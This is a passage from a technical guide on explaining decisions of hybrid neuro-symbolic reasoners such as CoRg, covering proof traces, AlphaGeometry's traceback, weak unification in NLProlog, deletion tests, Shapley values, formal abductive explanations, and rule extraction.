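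Why-provenance treats the rules as fixed and lists only the facts, so it needs an adjustment before it is of much use for CoRg. For both "freezing" and "cooling", the support would be the single fact that something froze. It would omit the axioms A1 and A2, which a reader most needs to inspect. Labeling each axiom and including the labels in the support fixes this. "Freezing" then rests on fact 1 and A1, and "cooling" on fact 1, A1 and A2.

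A fact may also have far more supports than anyone wants to read, many of them nearly the same. Calautti and colleagues choose a small number that differ as much as possible. For each pair of supports, they count the facts that appear in only one of the two, and they maximise the sum of these counts over all pairs. (The two supports above differ by three facts.) The problem is NP-hard even for a single fixed rule, so no fast method is known for solving it exactly in every case. In their experiments, exact solutions were practical for up to three explanations, which is probably as many as a reader would want. An approximate method mostly took less than a second even for more than three, and it always reaches at least half of the best possible total.

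If an explanation gives only one derivation, it can reasonably use either the shortest proof or the one with the fewest premises. These can differ, since a fact might follow in one step from three sentences of a story and also in four steps from just one of them. The one-step proof is easier to follow, but the proof from one sentence is easier to check against the text.

In CoRg, the scorer receives only words, so two derivations of the same fact affect its output in the same way. An explanation may therefore use the more readable derivation without misreporting the decision, as long as it presents it as a reason why the fact holds rather than as the derivation Hyper produced.

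### Traceback at scale in AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, applied the same method to hundreds of millions of proofs. The system combines a symbolic engine with a language model (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*). The engine derives everything it can from the givens of a geometry problem. If that doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes an extra point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 14.

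Traceback supplied the language model's training data. The team generated nearly a billion random sets of premises and let the engine derive all it could from them. They then traced back from the conclusions, and each trace gave a theorem with its proof. Removing duplicates left 100 million theorems. In about 9 million of these, the proof used points that the theorem's statement didn't need. The language model learned to propose these extra points, which a human solver has to think of.

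For geometric rules, the engine finds the parents of a statement much as in the frozen pond example. Algebra is harder, because the engine solves many equations at once and no single rule produces the result. Trinh and colleagues give an example with three equations:

a − b = b − c

d − c = a − d

b − c = c − e

The engine derives b = d from these equations. To find the parents, it looks for a minimal set of input equations that add up to the result, which is an optimisation problem. Rewriting the top two equations as a − 2b + c = 0 and −a − c + 2d = 0 and adding them gives 2d − 2b = 0, so those two are enough. A plain record of everything the engine used would also have included the third equation, which took part in the calculation even though the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

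Even when every step has as few parents as possible, the whole proof may contain unnecessary premises. AlphaGeometry therefore also removed each subset of the extra points in turn and reran the engine to see if it could still reach the goal. Twenty points have over a million subsets, so this soon becomes impractical. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) replaced this search with a greedy method. Their program tries leaving out one point at a time and discards that point for good if the goal can still be proved, so 20 points take 20 checks.

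The greedy method finds a set from which nothing more can be removed, but not always the smallest one. Suppose a goal follows from p alone and also from q and r together. If the program tries removing p first, it discards p, because q and r are enough. It must then keep both q and r, although p alone would have been enough.

The method also assumes that adding premises never makes a provable goal unprovable. This is true in pure logic, but not for an engine with a time limit, because extra axioms can cause a timeout. The assumption also fails for facts that hold on only one branch of Hyper's tree, since a new axiom may close that branch. So when a CoRg derivation is pruned by rerunning Hyper, an axiom can be counted as necessary only if Hyper finished the run without that axiom and did not derive the fact.

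Traceback can also show which premises in a question the engine didn't need. In a problem from the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's proof didn't use the premise that a point O is the midpoint of a side. The conclusion that three points lie on one line holds without it, although the original problem also requires one of the points to lie between the other two, which the more general theorem doesn't guarantee. Similarly, if no derivation behind the decisive words in a commonsense question goes back to "for the winter", the engine's contribution would have been the same without that phrase.

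AlphaGeometry2 kept the traceback and solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. Later solvers changed other parts. The solver in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) chooses extra points by heuristics instead of a neural network, preferring points that also lie on another line or circle. Euclid-Omni's engine starts from Euclid's *Elements*, partly so that its steps resemble school geometry. Trinh and colleagues had admitted that AlphaGeometry's low-level steps limited how readable its proofs were.

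In all these systems the trace covers the whole argument for the answer. It doesn't explain why the language model proposed a particular midpoint, but the proof is valid regardless. In CoRg, the network runs after the deduction and makes the choice, so an equally complete trace of the deduction covers much less of the decision.

### When the inputs are uncertain

A derived fact may be wrong because KnEWS picked the wrong sense of a word or because an axiom holds only most of the time. CoRg attaches no probabilities to its facts, but a system that does can use the trace to work out how much to trust a derived fact.

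Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that KnEWS read "froze" correctly. Two different axioms lead from freezing to cooling, and the chances that they apply here are 0.9 and 0.5. All the figures are invented, and the three uncertainties are independent of each other. A derivation is sound only if everything in it is right, so its probability is the product:

- Through the better axiom: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Through the weaker axiom: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

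An explanation that gives one derivation should use the better axiom. The probability that at least one derivation is sound is a different matter. Treating the two as independent gives 1 − (0.28 × 0.60), or about 0.83. That can't be right, because both derivations need the correct reading of "froze", which has a chance of only 0.8. The shared premise should count once:

0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.76

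The probabilities 0.72 and 0.40 are not enough for this calculation. It also requires knowing that the derivations share a premise, which is another reason to store the full supports and not just a score for each proof.

### Proofs that match similar symbols

Some hybrid reasoners attach numbers to proofs that look like probabilities but come from distances between vectors. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, built neural theorem provers, which compare symbols by their vectors, as CORGI later did. With the setting in their experiments, the score for matching symbols with vectors u and v is:

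k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖)

Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A proof's score is the lowest match score in it, and the goal's score is that of its highest-scoring proof.

Suppose the knowledge base contains the facts that Abe is Homer's father and that Homer is Bart's parent, and a rule that the father of a parent is a grandfather. The question is whether Abe is Bart's grandpa. If the vectors of "grandpa of" and "grandfather of" are 0.2 apart, the match scores about 0.82. Everything else in the proof matches exactly, so the proof scores 0.82 too.

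The prover may also find a much worse proof. It could match Abe with Homer (distance 0.5, score 0.61) and "grandpa of" with "parent of" (distance 0.7, score 0.50), and so "prove" the goal from the fact that Homer is a parent of Bart. This proof scores 0.50 and loses. But if the rule were missing, it might be the best one left, and the prover would return the goal with a score of 0.50. The score alone gives no hint that the proof has confused Abe with his son. (The distances are invented, but the family comes from Rocktäschel and Riedel.)

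NLProlog extends this approach to ordinary text. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019), in *NLProlog*, turn sentences into triples, each with two named things and the wording that connects them. A Prolog-style prover then reasons over the triples and accepts approximate matches, which they call weak unification. Their score for a match is the cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

s(u, v) = (1 + cos(u, v)) / 2

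NLProlog scores a proof by taking either the minimum or the product of its match scores, and this choice can change which proof ranks highest. A proof with three matches of 0.9 scores 0.9 under the minimum and about 0.73 under the product. A proof with two exact matches and one of 0.8 scores 0.8 under both, so it ranks below the first proof under the minimum but above it under the product.

The prover ignores matches that score below a threshold, which Weber and colleagues set to 0.5. On the rescaled measure, 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0, the value for vectors at right angles, so passing the threshold is hardly any evidence that two symbols mean the same. "Dog" and "car", with a cosine of 0.13 in Numberbatch, would score 0.565 and pass. NLProlog uses different vectors and raises the threshold whenever it finds a better proof, so it eventually rejects most bad matches.

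In one published proof, NLProlog correctly answered that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia, but it did so by treating the hall and the city of Saint Petersburg as similar enough to match. A trace that listed only the rules and facts would look sensible, since Saint Petersburg is in Russia, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the system had in effect mistaken a building for a city.

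Nor is this a rare accident. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong although a purely neural system had got them right. In 49% of them it had matched the wrong things, for example by choosing a record label because it came from the same country as the artist. In another 22% it had found the right things, but the sentence didn't express the relation in question. (In 25% its answer was also correct, but the benchmark expected a different one.)

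On MedHop, a test about interactions between drugs, the full system's accuracy was 65.8%. Removing all the rules lowered it to 64.3%, while removing the trained layer that adjusts the vectors of drugs and proteins lowered it to 37.1%. Accuracy on this test therefore depended mostly on the matches and very little on the rules. An explanation that prints the rules in full but hides the matches would leave out the part that mattered more.

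The trace should therefore show each approximate match as a separate step, with both symbols and the score. The weakest match should be the most prominent, especially where the lowest match score becomes the score of the whole proof. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, regards NLProlog's proof steps as checkpoints that people can inspect and change while the system runs, although the scoring inside each step remains opaque. That description is fair, but people can object to a match only if the trace shows it.

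Later systems have improved the matching. *NELLIE* (2022) scores a match by a neural network's confidence that one statement implies the other. This suits a proof better than similarity does, because implication has a direction. "Rex is a poodle" implies "Rex is a dog" but not the reverse, whereas cosine similarity is the same both ways. The network's confidence still comes without an explanation, so these matches belong in the trace as well.

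### Proofs that a network writes itself

A neural network can also produce the proof directly. An early example, *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020), takes facts and rules in plain English, along with a statement to judge as true or false. It adds three modules to the language model RoBERTa. One gives the answer, another picks the facts and rules that belong in the proof, and the third predicts the links between them. A final step ensures that the proof is connected and that, for example, no link runs directly from one fact to another.

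The output looks just like a recorded trace. The table shows how often the answer and the complete proof were right on artificial test questions. Depth is the number of reasoning steps a question needs.

| Depth | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| All questions | 99.3% | 87.1% |

For about a third of the questions at depth 5, PRover gave a correct answer but an incorrect proof. A single wrong link made a proof count as incorrect, and on average PRover got six of the seven links in such a proof right. Still, its answers can't depend on its proofs, because the answers stay almost perfect while the proofs get worse.

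The architecture also shows that the answer isn't derived from the proof, because the module that answers shares its encoding of the text with the other two modules but doesn't receive the proof. Saha and colleagues rightly argue that answers and proofs are consistent, since the answer was almost always right when the proof was, but this consistency doesn't make the proof the source of the answer. They mention that the answer could instead be predicted from the proof, which would come closer to a real trace.

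A proof of this kind can still be useful because a deduction engine can check each step, and if all of them hold, the proof shows that the answer is correct. It doesn't show why the network gave that answer. A recorded trace, by contrast, contains the steps the engine had to carry out to add the fact. A checked proof is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the statement follows, but not for one who wants to know whether the system will also be right next time.

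### What the trace leaves out

A recorded trace is faithful to how the engine derived a fact, but it leaves out other information about the run. For example, if Hyper ran out of time, its facts are only potentially derivable, but their traces look the same as any others. The explanation should therefore state whether Hyper finished, or at least use a phrase such as "before it stopped, the system had derived that ...".

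The trace of a fact also omits the possibilities that Hyper ruled out. In the example of the dog and the bone, one axiom closed the branch in which the bone was a plant. That axiom helped determine the final model, but it isn't a source of any fact on the open branch. Answering a question such as "Why didn't the system take the bone for a plant?" requires also storing each closed branch and the axiom that closed it.

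Negative statements in the text disappear for the same reason. Hyper can use the negated formula for "not good at math" only to close branches, so a trace has no fact to start from.

In the negation study, Schon and colleagues tried to save some of this information by rewriting the formula before Hyper receives it. Their program finds the word that the sentence really negates, narrows the negation to that word, and replaces the negated word with an opposite if WordNet has one (so "not good" becomes "bad"). They ran CoRg on the whole Story Cloze Test with and without this step, which gave 11,119 models to compare.

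| | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Empty models | 164 | 46 |
| Models with a single predicate | 307 | 261 |
| Distinct predicates per model, on average | 18.83 | 19.35 |

An empty model gives the scorer nothing to read and leaves nothing to trace, so cutting the number of empty models by 72% is an improvement for the texts concerned. The change over the whole set is small, about half a predicate per model. Schon and colleagues measured how much Hyper derived but gave no figures for the effect on CoRg's answers.

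The rewriting can also introduce errors. The best version of the program identified the negated word in two thirds of 126 negations from the Story Cloze Test, hand-labelled by the researchers. In the others it missed the word or picked a different one, and Hyper may then start from a formula that misrepresents the text. A trace that ends at the rewritten formula would present "bad" as the author's word, so it should also include the original words and the replacement.

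## Find out which derived facts moved the scorer

A trace shows how "cooling" got into CoRg's word list for the frozen pond, but that list may hold a hundred words, and most of them may have made no difference to the answer. CoRg's developers proposed, but did not implement, a way to find the ones that mattered with the word embedding. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Take the word list from the premise's model and the word list from the chosen answer's model.
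2. Compute the cosine similarity between each premise word and each answer word.
3. Keep the premise words with the highest similarities.
4. Look up the facts that contain those words, and trace each fact back to its axioms.

In the developers' example, the answer word "skate" is close to "winter", "freezing" and "cooling", so these three premise words count as relevant. Looking up "freezing" and "cooling" leads to the facts and axioms already traced for the frozen pond.

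The sketch doesn't settle how many words to keep, or what to do about words that occur on both sides. COPA's wording has "pond" in the premise and in both answers, so "pond" matches itself with a similarity of 1 and goes to the top of the ranking whichever answer CoRg picks. Ontology terms such as "instance" and "subclass" do the same. The developers noticed that these terms can't help to choose between the answers, and they considered removing them. A more general repair is to compare each premise word with both answers:

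r(w) = max cos(w, a) − max cos(w, b)

Here a runs over the words of the chosen answer and b over the words of the rejected one. "Pond" now gets 1 − 1 = 0, and "winter" counts only if it is closer to some word in the skating answer than to any word in the boating answer.

### Why similarity may name the wrong facts

Even with this repair, the procedure never uses the scorer. The similarity of "skate" and "winter" comes from Numberbatch and would be the same if the scorer had random weights. If "winter" had no effect on the scorer's output, the explanation would still name it. The procedure can also justify either answer. If CoRg had picked the boats, the procedure would have found premise words close to "boat", perhaps "lake" or "pool", and the explanation would have looked about as convincing.

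Similarity is a reasonable explanation to consider because the scorer uses the same Numberbatch vectors and combines premise and answer with a dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. If a premise word and an answer word have similar vectors, that product will tend to be large. If the network did nothing else, similarity would explain its decision fairly well.

But CoRg's network takes the dot product of the LSTM layers' encodings, not of the original vectors, and training can stretch, shrink or reverse any direction in those encodings. The layers after the dot product can also lower an answer's score when the value is large. The shared vectors still make similarity a reasonable guess about where to look first, but I would not rely on it for more than that.

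Siebert and Stolzenburg had earlier tried to answer COPA questions by distance alone, comparing the average of the Numberbatch vectors in the question with the average for each answer. This got fewer than half the questions right, and a simple feed-forward network on the word vectors got exactly half. These results show that closeness is a poor guide to the correct answer, but they don't show whether it predicts the scorer's answer. To test that, one would count how often the scorer picks the closer answer. If it does so only about half the time, there is no reason to treat the similarity ranking as an explanation of the scorer's choices.

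### Delete a word and rescore

It is easy enough to consult the scorer directly. Let W be the premise's word list, and let the margin m(W) be the score for skating minus the score for boats. The effect of a word w is the margin lost by deleting it:

effect(w) = m(W) − m(W without w)

To keep the example small, the premise's list has only four words. All the figures in this table, including the similarities, are invented. A positive effect means the word favoured skating over boats.

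| Word deleted | Similarity to "skate" | Skating | Boats | Margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | – |
| winter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 |
| freezing | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| cooling | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| pond | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

"Winter" is the word most similar to "skate" and "pond" is the least similar, yet "pond" is the only word whose deletion changes the answer. Deleting "winter" lowers the skating score by 0.08, more than any other deletion, but it lowers the boats score by the same amount, so the margin between them doesn't change. Anyone who looked only at the skating score would mistake "winter" for the main reason for the choice.

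The reverse test keeps only the words that an explanation names. Keeping only "winter", "freezing" and "cooling" leaves the same list as deleting "pond", so the scores are already in the last row of the table. Boats win by 0.60 to 0.57, so the three words picked out by similarity are not sufficient for the decision to choose skating. If "pond" alone gives 0.60 for skating and 0.57 for boats, skating still wins. A faithful explanation of this imaginary decision is that the word "pond" put skating ahead of boats. People wouldn't accept that as a reason, since boats go on ponds too, but a developer could see from it that the scorer has learned something odd.

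These tests take little computation. In the Story Cloze experiments of Schon and colleagues, a logical model had about 19 distinct predicates on average, so deleting each one in turn and rescoring both answers would take about 38 runs of a small network. Even 100 predicates would take only 200 runs. CoRg's best version averages over seven networks, which multiplies the work by seven. The seven results are worth examining separately, because if "pond" favours skating in four networks and boats in three, its effect depends mostly on the random numbers used to start training.

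The premise's list may contain both "froze" and "freezing". If either is enough for the scorer, deleting just one has no effect, and both look irrelevant. Deleting related words together reveals their effect. The LSTM layers are also sensitive to order, so part of a measured effect may come from moving the remaining words up the list. Shuffling the full list a few times shows how much the margin changes from order alone, and an effect no larger than that is noise.

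The most useful test for repairs is to delete an axiom, rerun Hyper and rescore, though this takes longer than deleting words. Without the axiom that turns `n1froze` into the concept of freezing, "freezing" and "cooling" would both disappear unless Hyper derived them another way.

CoRg's proposal selects only premise words, but the scorer also reads the answer's words. One should therefore also swap the premise for one from an unrelated question. If skating still outscores boats by the same margin, the premise didn't determine the choice, so no selection of premise facts can explain it.

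### Gradients and Shapley values

Deletion changes one word at a time. A gradient estimates the effects of all the words at once. For each of the 300 entries in a word's vector v, it gives the rate at which the margin would change if that entry rose slightly. Multiplying these rates by the entries and adding up gives an estimate of what the margin would lose if the whole vector shrank to zero:

g(w) = ∇m · v

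The estimate is good only if the margin changes at a steady rate on the way to zero, and in a neural network it usually doesn't. CoRg has a further problem with its last step, softmax, which converts two raw values into likelihoods p and 1 − p. The gradient through that step is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A network that has memorised its training questions will probably give likelihoods close to 0 or 1 for them, making the gradients tiny for every word, however much the words matter. Taking the gradient of the raw values instead avoids this.

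Shapley values deal better with words that duplicate each other. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here one adds the words to an empty list in every possible order, notes how much the margin changes when each word comes in, and averages the changes for each word:

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ m(S with w) − m(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other words, and n is the total number of words. Suppose the margin is 0.10 if the list contains at least one of "froze" and "freezing", and 0 otherwise. When both are in the list, deleting either word alone has an effect of 0. The Shapley calculation credits 0.10 to whichever of the two is added first and 0 to the other, so each averages 0.05 over all orderings. Shapley values always add up to the full list's margin minus the empty list's.

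An exact calculation has to score every possible subset, which is feasible for 19 words (524,288 subsets) but not for 100. The usual tools, such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), score only a sample of them.

*CQD-SHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to larger parts of a hybrid reasoner. The system answers queries over a knowledge graph, and it can evaluate each condition in a query either symbolically, from stored facts, or neurally, with a network that predicts missing facts. In one published case, a query has two conditions, and the table shows where a particular answer ranks among the candidates. (The rank of 285 is not printed but follows from the published Shapley values.)

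| First condition | Second condition | Rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| symbolic | symbolic | 56 |
| neural | symbolic | 33 |
| symbolic | neural | 285 |
| neural | neural | 61 |

Making the first condition neural gains 23 places when the second is symbolic and 224 when it is neural, for an average of 123.5. Making the second condition neural loses 229 places when the first is symbolic and 28 when it is neural, for an average of −128.5. The two averages add up to −5, which is the change from rank 56 to rank 61. The network's overall contribution looks negligible because its large benefit on the first condition is offset by its large harm on the second. The average of 123.5 also combines two very different gains, so printing the ranks too is worthwhile when there are only four.

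The same calculation would work for CoRg. One could split the premise's list into words from the sentence itself and words that Hyper added, then score the answers with neither group, each group alone, and both. These four lists are enough to measure how far the derived words together moved the scorer towards skating. If their Shapley value as a group is close to zero, it may not be worth explaining any single derivation.

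### Passing relevance down a proof

After a test has found the influential words, one might want to divide the credit among the facts and axioms behind them. Layer-wise relevance propagation does something similar inside a neural network. It starts with the output and shares it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two neurons below contributed 2 and 1 to it, they get 0.4 and 0.2. The process repeats down to the inputs, whose relevances add up to the output.

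Ye, Shindo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Meta-Symbolic Reasoning and Learning*, carried this over to proofs in a system called NEMESYS. A neural network looks at a picture and supplies facts with weights, for example that object 0 is a triangle, with weight 0.98. NEMESYS then reasons with meta-rules, which are rules about how to apply other rules. This lets it build a proof tree while it reasons. Nine further meta-rules compute how relevant a fact is to a conclusion. Within one proof, the relevance is a product:

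relevance = weight of the rule's conditions × weight of the rule × weight of the fact

A fact that doesn't occur in the proof gets a small preset value. If there are several proofs, a smoothed maximum combines the scores.

In the published example, the system concludes that objects 0 and 2 have the same shape. The facts that each is a triangle get the highest relevance scores, and the shape of object 1 scores much lower. This is correct but not very informative, because the proof consists of those two facts and a rule. Unlike the original method's scores, these don't divide up a total, so they can't be read as shares of the conclusion. For example, if the conditions weigh 0.98 × 0.98 and the rule weighs 1, each triangle fact gets about 0.94.

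NEMESYS is more useful for conclusions to which it gives a low weight. For example, it gives a weight of only 0.02 to the claim that objects 0 and 1 have the same shape, and its proof tree shows that the weak point is "object 1 is a triangle". For comparison, Ye and colleagues extended another system, DeepProbLog, to produce proof trees, but it could produce them only for true conclusions.

The method would add little to CoRg. Hyper's facts and axioms have no weights, so everything in a single derivation would get the same relevance. Deleting an axiom and rerunning the system gives more information. NEMESYS also stops at the facts the neural network supplied, without explaining why the network took object 0 for a triangle. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes this point about hybrid reasoners in general and suggests other methods for investigating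 where the symbols came from, such as identifying circuits inside the network.

### Proving that some inputs were enough

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, cover both parts, and their explanations come with a guarantee. They start from a strict version of the keep-only test. Let κ be a classifier that assigns class c to an input v. An abductive explanation is a set X of the input's features with this property:

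for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

The set must also be minimal, meaning that it loses the property if any feature is removed. The keep-only test on "pond" checked only the list where the other three words were absent. The strict version, with each word either present or absent, requires skating to win for all eight combinations of the other three. The invented figures above cover five of the eight, so the three lists that pair "pond" with exactly one other word would still need to be scored.

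Their method applies to systems in which a network reads several inputs separately and passes its results to a symbolic program. The method works backwards from the decision in two stages. In one example, the system compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 (digits a, b, c) on top and 101 (digits x, y, z) below, and decides that the top number is not greater than the bottom one.

1. Explain the symbolic decision. Assume the opposite, 4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z, and look for the smallest set of digits that contradicts it. The answer is a = 0 and x = 1, because the top number is then at most 3 and the bottom one at least 4.
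2. Explain the network's reading of those two digits, and only those. For each image, find a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the reading, whatever the other pixels look like.

The full explanation is the union of the two sets of pixels. The other four images are eliminated before the network is analysed. Formally, if the network computes κ_η and the program computes κ_σ, the decision is c = κ_σ(κ_η(x₁), …, κ_η(xₙ)). Stage 1 finds a minimal set Y of positions, and stage 2 finds a minimal set X_j for each position j in Y.

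Paul and colleagues state that the union is also minimal if the inputs are independent. This seems to hold when the network chooses between two symbols, as with binary digits. With more symbols, the union can contain pixels that the decision doesn't need. Suppose a rule only requires a digit other than 0, and the network reads a 3. Stage 2 keeps the pixels that distinguish the 3 from an 8, even though an 8 would have led to the same decision.

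They tested the method on three kinds of task: comparing binary numbers, checking whether a string of handwritten digits fits a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest path past eight ghosts on a 5 × 5 game board. For stage 2, they used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it on a laptop for three of the six test sets.

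| Method | Pattern, 6 digits (4,704 pixels) | Pattern, 10 digits (7,840 pixels) | Shortest path (10,000 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, full guarantee | 571 in 50 s | 1,422 in 2 min 42 s | 1,617 in 8 min 13 s |
| Two stages, guarantee only for similar images | 328 in 48 s | 742 in 2 min 18 s | 1,033 in 10 min 4 s |
| Two stages, SHAP for the network | 705 in 1 s | 1,570 in 1 s | 1,728 in 1 s |
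| SHAP on the whole hybrid | 406 in 8 min 31 s | 435 in 25 min 53 s | 456 in 20 h 46 min |
| SHAP on a purely neural system | 2,679 in 8 s | 4,474 in 10 s | 7,038 in 5 min 14 s |

Much of the benefit comes from stage 1, which kept between 2 and 8 of the game board's 25 cells, and 4 or 5 on average. This reduction also explains why the version that uses SHAP in stage 2 works reasonably well in a second, though without any guarantee.

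Applying SHAP to the whole hybrid system produced some of the smallest explanations, but it scattered their pixels across all the images, including those irrelevant to the decision. Paul and colleagues call the results meaningless. SHAP also took almost 21 hours for an average game board because it treated the system as a black box and couldn't use the rules to eliminate anything.

The set of pixels the program finds is guaranteed to be sufficient, but there may be many minimal sets. The order in which the program tries to discard pixels determines which one it finds. If it starts at the top of the image, the explanation ends up mostly at the bottom. Paul and colleagues discard dark pixels near the edges first, so that bright pixels near the centre remain. Their explanations are all valid, but they look sensible partly because of this order.

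CoRg has its parts in the opposite order, with the scorer last, so one would first find a set of words sufficient for the scorer's decision and then trace those words back through Hyper. These tools probably can't produce a full proof about the scorer, because CoRg's smallest network has about a million neurons. The digit networks had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, and Marabou already couldn't handle the purely neural systems in reasonable time.

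A weaker guarantee that covers only deleting words is practical. If an explanation keeps 5 of 19 words, the other 14 can be present or absent in 16,384 ways, and a computer can score all the resulting lists. However, Hyper could never produce many of these lists. In the frozen pond example, "cooling" depends on "freezing", so CoRg's words don't meet the independence condition.

### Later work on hybrid systems

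Most work since 2024 has still been on systems in which the network comes first. In *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), a network recognises an object's attributes, and a readable probabilistic structure predicts the class from them. The explanations identify the combination of attributes that contributed most to a prediction. For wrong predictions, they also show whether correcting an attribute would have led to the right class, which helps locate the fault.

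*Π-NeSy* (2025) uses its rules to produce statements of conditions that are sufficient to justify a result, and "even if" statements, which give conditions under which the result would still have held. The "even if" form suits the deletion test well. In the invented example, the statement "Even if the word 'winter' had been missing, CoRg would have chosen skating" would stop a reader from assuming that the winter mattered. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) continues the search for provable explanations, using abstraction and refinement.

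*DeepSWIP* (2026) answers counterfactual questions, such as what the system would have concluded if an object had been a cube. It runs the network once on an image, fixes the resulting probabilities for shape, size and colour, then changes a shape or size and recomputes the conclusion. This resembles deleting an axiom and rerunning Hyper, but it replaces a fact instead of removing it. Because the network's output stays fixed, the answer describes only the logical half of the system, and doesn't show what the network would have output if the object in the image had really been a cube.

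### What an explanation of a near-chance decision is worth

All of these tests can give a faithful account of a scorer that performs poorly, as CoRg's did. Its developers trained it on the 500 development questions of COPA. In cross-validation, where they repeatedly trained on 450 questions and tested on the other 50, it answered an average of 98.4% of the training questions correctly, but only 50.2% of the others. They then chose the most promising settings, combined seven networks into an ensemble and repeated the test 30 times.

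| Benchmark | Input to the scorer | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | derived facts | 52.51% | 49.30–56.10% |
| COPA | plain text | 55.57% | 53.80–57.00% |
| Story Cloze Test | plain text | 70.17% | 69.05–71.51% |

A score of 52.51% on 500 test questions is about 263 correct answers, compared with the 250 expected from guessing. Guessing would often do that well, since its standard deviation on 500 questions is about 11. Repeating the test 30 times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the questions were the same each time. The plain text did better than the derived facts by about 15 questions. The developers doubted that this was a general trend, but the results show no sign that the deductions helped. Even a simple method based on how often words occur together had scored 58.8% on COPA.

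The developers blame the small amount of training data, which is plausible because the network has a million neurons and was trained on only about a thousand pairs. Adding more background knowledge didn't raise the accuracy, but it made the results vary less.

COPA itself is no longer a challenge. OpenCodePapers' *question answering on copa* lists a score of 100% for a fine-tuned version of Google's language model PaLM in 2022. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.6% on the English questions for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute such saturation partly to better systems and partly to test questions that have probably ended up in the training data. The COPA questions have been public since 2011, so memorization may have raised some of these scores.

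Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than judging how likely each one is. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, split 105 COPA test questions into 210 single inferences and had 25 to 30 people rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 100. Eight language models rated very likely and very unlikely results much as people did, but they rarely gave the mid-scale ratings that people often gave. CoRg's two likelihoods deserve at least as much caution. A score of 0.62 for skating is useful for comparison with the score for boats, but CoRg's tests don't show that it means a 62% chance.

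A rough calculation shows that a correct answer from CoRg is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose the system can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of two options at random for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so an accuracy of 52.51% gives a k of about 5%. About nine in ten of its correct answers would then be right by chance. An explanation that presents the facts behind a correct answer as good reasons for it would therefore usually be wrong, even if those facts did move the scorer.

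The scorer was probably trained on question 13, the frozen pond, and its right answer, because COPA's development questions are numbers 1 to 500. Given its near-perfect accuracy on those questions, it would very likely pick skating from memory. The similarity of "skate" to "winter" would then have little effect on the choice, and a deletion test might well find that some arbitrary word identified the question.

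Explanations of near-chance decisions are still useful for debugging. A developer should run the deletion tests on questions the scorer has never seen, including both those CoRg gets right and those it gets wrong. If the influential words look just as sensible when CoRg is wrong, a sensible-looking explanation is no reason to trust its answer.

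## Extract rules from the trained network

Deletion tests explain one decision at a time. A developer who wants to know how CoRg's scorer will treat the next question needs a description of the whole network, which rule extraction tries to provide. A person can follow the extracted rules by hand, look for odd conditions and predict what the network will do.

Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, reviewed 132 extraction methods and sorted them into two families. Decompositional methods inspect the inside of the network, such as its weights. Pedagogical methods only feed in inputs and record the outputs. Other authors call mixtures of the two "eclectic", but Ciatto and colleagues count a method as decompositional if it inspects even part of the network's interior.

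Nearly half of the 132 methods only query the network, without reading its weights, so in principle they work with any trained classifier. A method that reads weights fits one kind of network, sometimes only with a fixed number of layers. Most of the methods expect data in tables and produce lists of rules about single named features. The reviewers found working software for only 27 of the methods, and 10 of those came as reusable libraries, so trying one on CoRg will probably mean writing the code.

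### Reading the weights: KBANN

KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) builds a network from hand-written rules and then trains it on examples. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a method for extracting rules from the trained network. The method produces M-of-N rules, which apply if at least M of N listed conditions are true.

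Take a unit with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every input has a weight of 2, and the unit has a bias of −3. It fires if the total is above zero:

2a + 2b + 2c − 3 > 0

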